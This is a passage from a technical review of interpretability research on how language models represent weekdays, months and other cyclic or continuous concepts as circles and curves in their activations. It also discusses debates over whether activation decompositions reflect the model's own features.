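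They measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer that Friday would imply. For comparison, they copied the whole activation from a prompt about Friday, copied only its first five principal components, or replaced the activation with the average. In early layers, intervening on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, and usually better than copying the five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day or month to the last token.

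The comparison with the five components is not quite fair. When the researchers copied those components, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, so it could still contain traces of Monday, which the circle intervention erased. The comparison with the whole activation is more informative, and it shows that two dimensions contain most of the information about the day that later layers use.

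The same method worked with the weekday circle that the researchers had found by grouping SAE elements. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted in that plane gave an average score difference of −2.01, where negative values mean that the model preferred the new answer. A circle fitted directly to the activations gave −2.58. The SAE plane transferred better to layer 6, where the layer 8 fit gave −2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03). These results link the circle from the unsupervised search to the model's answers.

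The researchers also tried positions that don't normally occur, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. They concluded from Mistral's answers that the angle encodes the day.

These experiments show that later layers get the day in question from the plane, but none of the comparisons tested whether the models depend on the order of the days around the circle. A plane with the seven days in scrambled order would identify the day equally well, provided that later layers could read it.

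### The circle of the answer

If the model rotates the starting day around the circle, the answer should also appear on a circle. Engels and colleagues looked for one at the last token, where the model prepares its answer, but the leading principal components did not show it. They suspected that information about the two inputs was hiding it, and removed that information with a method they call explanation via regression. They modelled each activation as

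activation ≈ part for the starting day + part for the number of days + remainder

The first part depends only on the starting day and the second only on the number of days, and each takes one of seven values. The remainder contains what depends on the combination of the two. In layer 25 of Mistral, the questions formed a very clear circle in the first two principal components of the remainder, arranged by their answers.

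The researchers added further terms to the regression, including the cosine and sine of the answer's angle, and could then follow this circle as it grew between layers 17 and 29. They found no sign that attention heads compute the answer before layer 25, which left the MLPs as the remaining candidate. They suggested that the MLPs may use something like the Clock algorithm for adding numbers.

The evidence for that last step is indirect. The researchers did not intervene on the answer's circle, and layer 25 is late in a 32-layer model. However the model worked out "Thursday", it would then have to prepare to output the word. If the vectors for the seven day names lie on a circle, that preparation would also produce a circle.

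### An addition module in Llama-3.1-8B

Goodfire's May 2026 post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how Llama-3.1-8B uses the sum 8 + 6 = 14 to work out that six months after August is February. The full study, *Arithmetic in the Wild*, covers months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

The researchers located the addition with distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions such that copying the activation along them from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. The researchers trained separate directions for the starting month, the number of months and the answer, and tested them on held-out pairs of prompts.

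Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either of the two inputs at the last token gave the predicted answer in more than 98 per cent of weekday tests. Just after that MLP, swapping the inputs worked much less well, but swapping the answer now worked in 98 per cent of tests. The results for months and hours were similar. This MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs.

To find out what form the answer takes at this point, the researchers copied it between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For sums of up to 24, the model gave the matching month about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, produced 14 or sometimes 114. These copies from months gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than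 60 per cent of cases, and never made the model answer with a month. Because the researchers had not trained the directions for this transfer, the results are stronger evidence than the swaps within one task.

The sums use the number circles described earlier. The researchers trained linear readings on ordinary addition and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same readings also showed circles in the calendar tasks. The researchers could steer the answer towards a month by setting these circles to the matching number, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Even then the result varied between prompts, and steering "three months after January" largely failed. Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but in a footnote to the same post it calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of these unnatural magnitudes.

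Experiments on individual neurons provide better evidence. The researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer 18 MLP, whose outputs lie largely along the directions for the answer to ordinary sums. They then set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
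| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days later | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, 1 to 12 months later | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 hours later | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

These neurons pass both halves of a causal test, since keeping them preserves most of the model's accuracy and removing them destroys much of it. But the model still answers 37 per cent of month questions correctly without them, far more than chance, so some of the calculation must happen outside these neurons.

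The neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Every neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the activation, and adding angles requires such products. For example, in one neuron with period 5, one reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours is one more than a multiple of five. The six neurons in its group each add a vector to the plane for period 5, and the total points roughly towards the correct remainder. Two other neurons track whether the sum is even or odd. Removing just those two shifted some probability from the right month to its neighbours.

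Weekdays fit this account less well because they have no standard numbering. If Monday is 1, the numbers that appear in addition prompts are four too high, as if the model counted Monday as 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0. The two conventions may be compatible, because Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the researchers steered weekdays using only periods 2, 5 and 10. These periods determine only a number's last digit, so they cannot distinguish 0 from 10. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

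### Four months after October

Both accounts can produce the right answer to "What month is four months after October?" To compare them, let January be month 1 and place month m at 30m degrees on the month circle. Longer periods are possible, but five circles are enough to show the difference.

| Circle | October | Four months | Result | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months (period 12) | 300° | 120° | 60° | February |
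| Numbers, period 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | an even number |
| Numbers, period 5 | 0° | 288° | 288° | remainder 4 after division by 5 |
| Numbers, period 10 | 0° | 144° | 144° | last digit 4 |
| Numbers, period 20 | 180° | 72° | 252° | 14, if the sum is below 20 |

On the month circle, the rotation continues past December to February without an extra step. The number circles give 14, which the model still has to convert to February. The numbers 4 and 14 share the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model needs a circle with a longer period, or some other record of size, to tell 14 (February) from 4 (April).

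The two accounts agree about some interventions and disagree about others:

| Intervention | Prediction if the sum uses the month circle | Prediction if the sum uses number circles |
|---|---|---|
| Move October to July's position on the month circle, at the month's own token in an early layer | November, because 210° + 120° = 330° | November, because 7 + 4 = 11 |
| Make the same move in a month plane at the last token, just before the sum | November | still February |
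| Copy the result into an addition prompt, and do the same for "one month after January" | the same outcome for both, because both are February | 14 and 2 |

The first row describes the kind of intervention that Engels and colleagues made. Its success supports both accounts equally, because a model that adds numbers must still identify the month before converting it into a number.

The experiment in the third row distinguishes between the accounts, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports one like it. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers in addition prompts. For many questions it answered wrongly, the model had still computed the right sum. The sums 3 and 15 have the same position on a twelve-point circle, so the model must have kept information that isn't in the month circle.

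The study does not report the intervention in the second row. The researchers looked for a circle of answers at the last token and could not reliably find one before layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available after layer 18. They searched only the first five principal components, where Engels and colleagues had also failed to see the answer's circle until they removed the effects of the inputs. Layer 18 could still contain a circle that the search missed. The evidence from copied sums and the 28 neurons does not depend on that search.

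### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' measurements conflict much less than their interpretations. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token in early layers, while the later study examined the last token in layer 18. The measurements could both be right if a model reads the month from a circle, adds numbers and then puts the answer back on a circle.

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) put the questions of Engels and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a newer version of Mistral 7B. They intervened by adding the difference between the average activations for two months. Changing the starting month at its own token worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer at the last token worked in the last third. This supports the sequence of steps, but because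 they did not isolate a circle, it does not show what shape the model uses at each step.

The main disagreement is about how the model does the addition. Engels and colleagues suggested a Clock-like algorithm on the calendar circle. The later study contradicts this for Llama-3.1-8B, but it did not test Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. Both of those models have suitable number circles. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both models, and could often change a number as intended by intervening on these circles. Whether either model uses them for calendar sums is unknown.

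Error patterns don't settle whether the model calculates with the circle. Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68 per cent when it was between 13 and 24, and 31 per cent when it was larger. The researchers argue that rotation around a circle would be equally easy from any starting month. However, 78 of the 144 month questions used by Engels and colleagues also pass the end of the year, and Llama 3 8B got only one of them wrong. Mistral got 13 of those 78 wrong, and 6 of the other 66. The difficulty evidently depends on the model, the wording or the scoring. Most of Mistral's errors were one month too early. A reliable even–odd circle should prevent such errors, but Mistral may have counted the starting month as the first step.

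Engels and colleagues call the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, and write on their conference poster, "Yes, the circle is causal!" Changing the circle does change the answer. But "fundamental unit" implies that the model calculates with the circle as a whole, and in Llama-3.1-8B the addition uses other parts. These seem to be planes for remainders after division by 5, 10 and 20, together with a simple even–odd feature. Since most of them are also two-dimensional, the addition module gives little support to the view that every feature is a single direction.

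The model may still use the month circle after the addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves open how the model turns 14 into February, and a circle with period 12 would suit that step. Fourteen steps of 30 degrees make 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, which is February. If the model used the circle this way, changing a month plane after layer 18 should change the answer but not the sum of 14. The study also tested only questions that add time. The model might use positions on the circle to compare two months, as in "How many months are there from July to September?", even if it does not use them for addition.

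## Do positions between the named values mean anything?

Calendar questions start and end on named days, so they can't show whether the rest of the circle represents anything. Researchers usually construct the rest by averaging the activations for each weekday and fitting a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, typically a cubic spline (a chain of short curves that join without corners). A spline can pass through any seven points in any order, and only the fitting rule determines its path between Tuesday and Wednesday. The arcs between the days could represent times such as Tuesday night, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing.

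### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven day names. The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day and the late version closer to the next, as one would expect if the ring represented time. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. But they only plotted the shifts, and did not check whether phrases unrelated to time cause similar ones or whether the shifts affect the model's output. When they swept the activation around the whole disc, they recorded only the highest-scoring answer. That answer has to switch from one day to the next at some angle, whether or not the positions between days mean anything.

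Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made a more ambitious case for following the curve. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", took the activations at layer 28 of 32, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a spline through them. They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlation fell to 0.89. In the same test on months, it fell from 0.89 to 0.53.

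The researchers then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes a word that wasn't a day became more likely than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs were on average 2.8 times closer to the output curve when the activation followed the curve than when it followed the straight line. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

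These results show that cutting across the ring is a poor way to steer, but they are weaker evidence about whether positions along the arcs between days mean anything. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the days would appear in order even if the arcs between them meant nothing. A better test would look only at neighbouring days, but there the two methods hardly differ, because on an ideal ring the arc is never more than a tenth of the radius from the straight line. The output curve is also a spline through seven averages, so being close to it between two days doesn't show that an output is natural. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, describes the activations as seven clusters with a path fitted through them.

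The advantage of the curve may also depend on the set-up. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) reports nearly the same distance from natural outputs for a spline and a straight line, for weekdays (0.0996 and 0.0995) and for months (0.115 and 0.112). The weekday comparison is weak evidence because the intended day became the top answer in only 29 per cent of cases. But the intended month always became the top answer, and the curve still had no advantage.

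In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) drew random points from the whole length of two splines, one for days and one for years, including the arcs between named values. They mixed each point into the model's activation and scored whether the text that followed was about days or years. Splines performed about as well as the best other steering methods. However, a text about Tuesday counts as a success for a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so this score can't show that the halfway point has its own meaning.

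### Steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs directly. They fitted the same kind of spline using neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", but steered at the weekday's own token in layer 2. They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

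They also measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change to the layer 2 activation alters the activation in a late layer. They measured it at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. These low-sensitivity regions extended outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them.

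| Direction of the tiny change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction at right angles to the ring's dimensions | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The first row suggests that later layers sort positions on the ring into seven days, since the ratio would be near 1 if they read the ring continuously. Earlier work found that normal activations tend to lie in regions where small changes in any direction have little effect. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the arcs look unlike normal activations by this standard. The last two rows support this argument only modestly in Llama and Mistral, and not at all in GPT-2 XL. The researchers say it is not yet clear whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations.

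The seven minima might exist only because there are seven weekday words. Moving around the ring strongly changes the scores for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on as possible next words, even when those words are very unlikely. Excluding all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) and recalculating the output probabilities shrank the overall effect considerably, but the seven peaks remained. Each weekday word's score changed most near its own day, whereas the words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely had nothing to do with weekdays. Their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than the vectors of random words were. Weekday words therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully account for it.

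A continuous ring could also produce steps in the output. In a sentence about a missed train, the difference between Monday morning and Monday night matters little for predicting the next words, so later layers might round a precise time to the nearest day. By layer 2, few layers have added context to the activation, so it probably still depends mostly on which of the seven day tokens is present. Whether activations ever fall on the arcs between days is therefore at least as important as how the model responds to points there.

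### Where "late on Monday" goes

Gupta and colleagues ran a broader version of the "midnight on Tuesday" test that Olah proposed, using sentences of the form "It was 3 pm on Monday" for 22 clock hours and all seven days. They read the activation at the weekday token, which comes after the time, so the activation can include information about the time.

The hour had its own direction. The first principal component followed the hour almost entirely, while the second and third contained the weekday ring. Almost all (99.8 per cent) of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

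Within the plane, early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the angle changed steadily through the week and each day's average represented noon, midnight would be about 26 degrees from that average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

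To test whether the model uses these small shifts, the researchers gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the activation at "Wednesday" by up to half the distance to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Changes of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the weekday token carries a time of day that the model can use, but the ring doesn't represent it.

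This result suggests that "late on Monday" is represented as the sum of a day and a time of day, stored in nearly perpendicular directions, rather than as a single position on a weekly cycle. The time of day has real intermediate values, but they lie along a different line.

### Uncertain days and ordinary text

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty. The researchers wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and read the activation at the full stop. If the model blended the two days, the activation for a sentence that favours both equally should lie halfway between the angles for the two days.

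Activations stayed near the angle of one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the preference weakened. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. This fits the idea that the angle encodes the day and the distance from the centre encodes the strength of the preference. Averages can mislead here, because the mean of two separate clusters lies in the gap between them even if no activation does. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern. The evidence is weaker for neighbouring days, which are the pairs at either end of a single arc, because their clusters were too close together to separate cleanly.

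The last test required no guess about what the arcs might mean. The researchers collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and examined the rest. At first the gaps between days seemed full, because activations for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart.

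To find the source of this scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters, so different contexts had mostly shifted the entire ring sideways. Subtracting the average removes such a shift but not a rotation, since turning a ring doesn't move its centre. The method would therefore have detected a context, such as a description of a late evening, that turned all seven days towards their successors.

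However, English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night" or "Tuesday at noon". A language model's activation at "Monday" can't reflect words that come later, so the excerpts contain few of the phrases most likely to fill the arcs. The activation at "night" might combine the day and the time differently. But the ring became much smaller at tokens after the weekday, which makes this possibility less likely without ruling it out.

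### How the layer and the prompt matter

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues found steps, but the two teams changed activations at different places in the model. Wurgaft's team changed the activation at the end of an arithmetic question, four layers before the output. Gupta's team changed the activation at the weekday's token, near the start of the model's computation.

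A smooth change in probability is easy to produce near the output. Suppose that at the average activation for Tuesday, the score for the word "Tuesday" is 4 points above the score for "Wednesday", and that the difference changes steadily to 4 points in the other direction as the activation moves to Wednesday. The standard formula that turns scores into probabilities then gives these shares to the two words:

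| Position between the two days | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" |
|---|---|---|
| At Tuesday | 98% | 2% |
| A quarter of the way | 88% | 12% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters of the way | 12% | 88% |
| At Wednesday | 2% | 98% |

The model would not need to represent a time between the two days to produce this transition. By contrast, many later layers can enlarge or suppress a small difference in layer 2.

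Gupta and colleagues separated the effects of layer and prompt by repeating their measurements on the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token in layer 2 again produced steps, and the model was 3.56 times more sensitive to movement along the ring between the days than at the days themselves. Steering at the end of the same questions in layer 28 produced smooth changes, so the arithmetic prompt alone doesn't cause the smoothness. As in other studies of calendar questions, steering the starting day worked only in the earlier layers, and steering the answer worked only in the later ones.

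The two teams therefore studied different rings, one for the day in the question and one for the day in the answer. Positions between days might be meaningful on the answer's ring even if they are not on the question's ring. If the model assigns substantial probability to both "Thursday" and "Friday" as the next word, a position between them could represent that split. One could test this with questions on which the model divides its probability between two neighbouring days. If so, the unmodified activations for those questions should lie along the arc between the two days, in proportion to the probabilities.

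### Concepts with real values in between

Unlike weekdays, some concepts have real values between the named ones. Dates such as 15 January fall between the names of the months, and the loops of calendar dates include them. The car's position in the valley also varies continuously. Wurgaft and colleagues had recordings of the car all along the slope, so their curve did not have to cross gaps without data. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays and left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

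Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, examined the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, recorded as decimal years. The prompts gave Llama 2 7B only a work's title and creator, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". Modell then searched for smooth functions of the date that a linear function of the activation could predict, and built a curve from them. The dataset averaged about 420 works per year, so real examples lay all along the curve. Steering along the curve also influenced the release year the model gave. However, the method favours smooth curves because it penalises sharp bends, and answers in whole years can't show whether a position partway through a year means anything.

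Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that is continuous by definition. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution, or bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched this distribution. They varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and separately its standard deviation, which measures its width. In each case, the activations formed a smooth curved line.

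Linear classifiers could tell the nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99 per cent in the last. The directions they used changed gradually with the mean, and the researchers report approximating the direction for 350 by combining those for 300 and 400. A classifier trained on one pair of neighbouring means did well only on nearby pairs, so no single direction worked across the whole range.

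Steering produced a result that has no equivalent for weekdays. The researchers tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Moving along the curve roughly achieved this. Moving halfway along the straight line to 700 also gave a mean of 500, but the distribution became much too wide. An equal mixture of the bell curves at 300 and 700 would also be too wide, with a standard deviation of 224. So believing the mean is 500 is clearly different from being undecided between 300 and 700.

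But the curve passed through the measured average for 500, so the experiment did not test a gap between measured values. Steering to 525 would not help much, since an even mixture of the distributions for 500 and 550 has a standard deviation of 103, almost the same as a true intermediate. The distributions would have to be much narrower, with a standard deviation of 20, for example, for the mixture to show two peaks instead of the single peak of a true intermediate. The researchers also steered in the last layer, where smooth changes are easiest to obtain.

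The model did not follow the curve when it changed its estimate. The researchers gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to a mean of 700. Its predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became much wider, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. They did not pass through narrow distributions at 400, 500 and 600. The activation also was not a simple sum of one part for the mean and another for the standard deviation. If it were, the two curves would be enough to predict the activation for any combination of the two, but these predictions missed the measured averages. The activations for day and hour look much closer to a sum.

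In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They fitted a linear map from eight principal components to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, the best layers explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. Because the map places a left-out object in roughly the right part of the sphere, the space between the other objects has some meaning.

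The researchers also checked whether the stars were arranged as on a flat chart, where one coordinate jumps from 360 degrees to 0 at the edge, but they found no trace of that coordinate. They didn't find any consistent sign that distance from the centre of the sphere encodes a star's distance from Earth, either.

It is less clear that the models use the sphere. The sphere almost disappeared from the leading components with more general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be". The original prompts call for a neighbouring object, so two nearby stars might have similar activations just because the model is about to name the same neighbour. When asked directly for coordinates, models could place most objects other than constellations to within one degree, far more precisely than the sphere does. The seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, did this without a clearly readable sphere. Berdnikov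 and Liokumovich did not try steering, which could test whether models use the sphere. One could move an activation to an empty patch of sky between two constellations and check whether the model names the constellations around it.

Hue and pitch would allow similar tests. The colour ring in Llama-3.1-8B includes intermediate hues, but the researchers steered it just before the model named a colour. Steering earlier, at the end of the code, would show whether the output changes steadily with hue or in steps at "green" and "blue". For pitch, 269.3 hertz lies halfway between C and C♯. If the model represents pitch continuously, its activation for that tone should lie between those for the two notes, and steering to that position should make the model treat C and C♯ as equally close.

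## What does a reduction imply about what the model represents?

An accurate description of a model's activations can still be wrong about the model. In a 2025 essay, researchers at Apollo Research argued that this is likely when people decompose activations without looking at what the network does with them. They suggest finding features of the activations by describing the vectors in as few bits as possible, and finding features of the model by making a diagram of the whole computation as simple as possible.

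In their example of red and blue squares and circles, the sparsity objective favours an SAE with one element for each of the four colour-shape combinations, even if later layers read colour and shape as separate variables. Each object then activates only one element, whereas separate elements for colour and shape would require two.

If colour and shape have perpendicular directions, the four combinations of two colours and two shapes sit at the corners of a square. They therefore also lie on a circle, like the ring of four seasons. A researcher could describe them as a ring, four states or two attributes, and each description would fit the activations perfectly. The researcher can only tell which one the model uses by looking at the later layers.

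Some structure in the activations may play no part in the computation. The essay describes a hypothetical network whose two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, although the network treats them as unrelated. The curve will appear in the activations because it is in the data. In another example, an SAE divides a curve into 500 pieces, while the model uses 100 directions, most of them coarse and a few very fine. A weekday circle could be like this if later layers needed to separate Friday from Saturday precisely but rarely needed to separate Tuesday from Wednesday.

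One reader objected that finding the right concepts at the wrong level of detail is still useful, because anyone who knows the effects of "red square" and "red circle" can work out the effect of "red". One of the essay's authors replied that the same defence would justify studying single neurons, which describe the activations without any error, and that the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out how the model uses them. The reader's point seems right for a practical tool, since seven elements, one for each day, may be enough to detect mentions of Tuesday. But it doesn't help determine whether those elements are the model's own units.

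### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The example of the coloured shapes suggests that later layers will determine which description is correct. But Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, described an imaginary language model whose later layers would support two descriptions at once.

The model has a direction for each of a thousand animals. These directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes stand for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, so the direction for "elephant" combines the fifty attributes in the amounts typical of elephants. Some circuits, meaning parts of the network that each carry out one step, use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use a single attribute. One uses furriness to predict problems for people with allergies, and another uses the size direction for houses and economies as well as animals.

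Both the animals and the attributes are features of this model, but no single sum can include them all. A version with two attributes and four animals shows why.

| Animal | Size | Furriness |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Elephant | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Rabbit | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Frog | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The activation for an elephant is 0.71 × size − 0.71 × furriness. It is also 1 × elephant, because the elephant direction is that same combination. Suppose a researcher builds a dictionary from all six directions and gives each the weight that a circuit would read. The elephant's activation then comes out as

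1 × elephant + 0.71 × size − 0.71 × furriness = (1.41, −1.41)

which is twice the true value of (0.71, −0.71). Halving every weight corrects the total, but the weights no longer match what the circuits read. A circuit that reads along the elephant direction still receives 1, of which 0.5 now comes from the elephant element and 0.25 from each attribute. A diagram of the network would show three inputs to a circuit that reads one feature. In the full example, the elephant circuit would have extra connections to fifty attributes, and the size circuit would have extra connections to a thousand animals.

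People often treat two claims as one: that every feature has a single, linearly readable direction, and that the activation is the sum of the features' contributions. The first can be true when the second is false. On the weekday circle, for example, Tuesday's activation can be written as 0.62c + 0.78s, where c and s are the circle's two axes, or as 1 times the Tuesday direction. If different circuits use these two descriptions, a sum that includes both counts each day twice.

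### Are the attributes the real units?

Several readers of Bushnaq's post thought the attributes were the real units, because they can vary freely and the animals are only combinations of them. This model couldn't represent an elephant with all the attributes of a rabbit, because that combination would be a rabbit. On this view, a model has a concept of an elephant only if it also has a label direction that stays the same whatever the elephant's attributes are.

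Bushnaq accepted that the model can't represent an elephant without its attributes, but pointed out that it can add "tiny" to "elephant" and still trigger the circuits for elephant facts. How well this works depends on the number of attributes. In the table, moving the elephant one unit towards "small" gives (−0.29, −0.71). The elephant reading is then 0.29 and the frog reading is 0.71, so the tiny elephant is closer to a frog than to an elephant. With fifty equally important attributes, the elephant direction still has length 1, but its size component is only 0.14. The same change then lowers the elephant reading from 1 to 0.86, while the readings for most other animals stay near zero.

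Bushnaq mainly replied that treating the attributes as the only units makes the network harder to explain, because a circuit that stores one fact about elephants then appears to have fifty inputs. One could equally call the network's neurons the base units, since everything in it is a combination of their activations, but that rarely helps anyone understand it. Bushnaq also thought the problem would remain if each animal had a label in fifty further dimensions, though he wanted to check this.

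Another reader asked what would happen if someone trained the model further on a new fact, such as the Scrabble score of each animal's name. The model might add a fifty-first attribute. An old circuit for "afraid of mice" would still use the original fifty, while a new circuit might use all fifty-one, so the two would share no single elephant feature. If the model had a separate label for elephants, both circuits could use that label.

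Bushnaq answered that further training can also shift the elephant direction in an ordinary model while old circuits keep reading the old one. In either case, a good tool should report two related but distinct features. If the new attribute matters as much as each of the others, the old and new elephant directions would be only 8 degrees apart. After fifty new attributes, they would be 45 degrees apart.

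Nothing remains of the elephant vector once its attributes are removed, so the objection is right about what the vector is made of. But the example includes circuits that read the combination, so the objection is wrong about what the model uses. The argument from further training suggests an experiment, though it doesn't refute Bushnaq either. If a concept consists of its attributes, teaching the model a new attribute should move the concept in the direction of that attribute. If the movement only reduces interference between crowded features, its direction should have little to do with what the model learned.

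Bushnaq's argument proves that such a model is possible, but not that language models are like this. The argument fits the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, of a feature as a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. By that definition, "elephant" and "size" can both be features, and so can the weekday circle and the direction for Tuesday. The review adds that a structure that meets the definition may be only one of several for the same concept.

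### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq's proposed solution is to start from the computation. A network's weights are the fixed numbers, arranged in matrices, that turn one activation into the next. One can write a weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. In the animal model, one component could read "elephant" and another "size". Both can appear in the sum without double counting, because the sum now has to reproduce the weights rather than the activation. The directions the components read are then the candidates for the model's features.

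Any matrix can be split into such components in many ways, some of which reveal nothing about how the model works. For example, a decomposition could be a look-up table, with a separate component to reproduce the model's output on each text in the training data.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a method that excludes such tables. A second network estimates how important each component is at each token, and is trained to mark few as important. The method then removes the unimportant components, partly or completely, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output the most. The output should stay the same every time. A look-up table fails this test because the components for other texts interfere whenever some of them remain.

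The same test should stop the method from splitting a circle into pieces, as the researchers argue for two-dimensional mechanisms in general. Suppose a layer passes on a day's position in the weekday plane unchanged. Two components, one for c and one for s, are enough for all seven days. A decomposition with one component per day also gives the correct output for Tuesday if the other six components are absent. But if Monday's component remains, the output is Tuesday's vector plus 0.62 times Monday's, which is 47 per cent too long and points 19 degrees too far towards Monday. If all seven remain, the output is 3.5 times the correct length.

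The result is different if the layer treats the days separately. Suppose it has seven neurons, each responding only when the score for its own day exceeds 0.8. On Tuesday, the scores for Monday and Wednesday are 0.62, so their neurons stay off whether or not their components remain. Seven components then pass the test, and only one is important at a time. In principle, this method can distinguish a layer that uses the whole plane from one that contains seven day detectors. An SAE trained on the activations can't distinguish them, because the activations are the same in both cases.

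### How far the method had got by 2026

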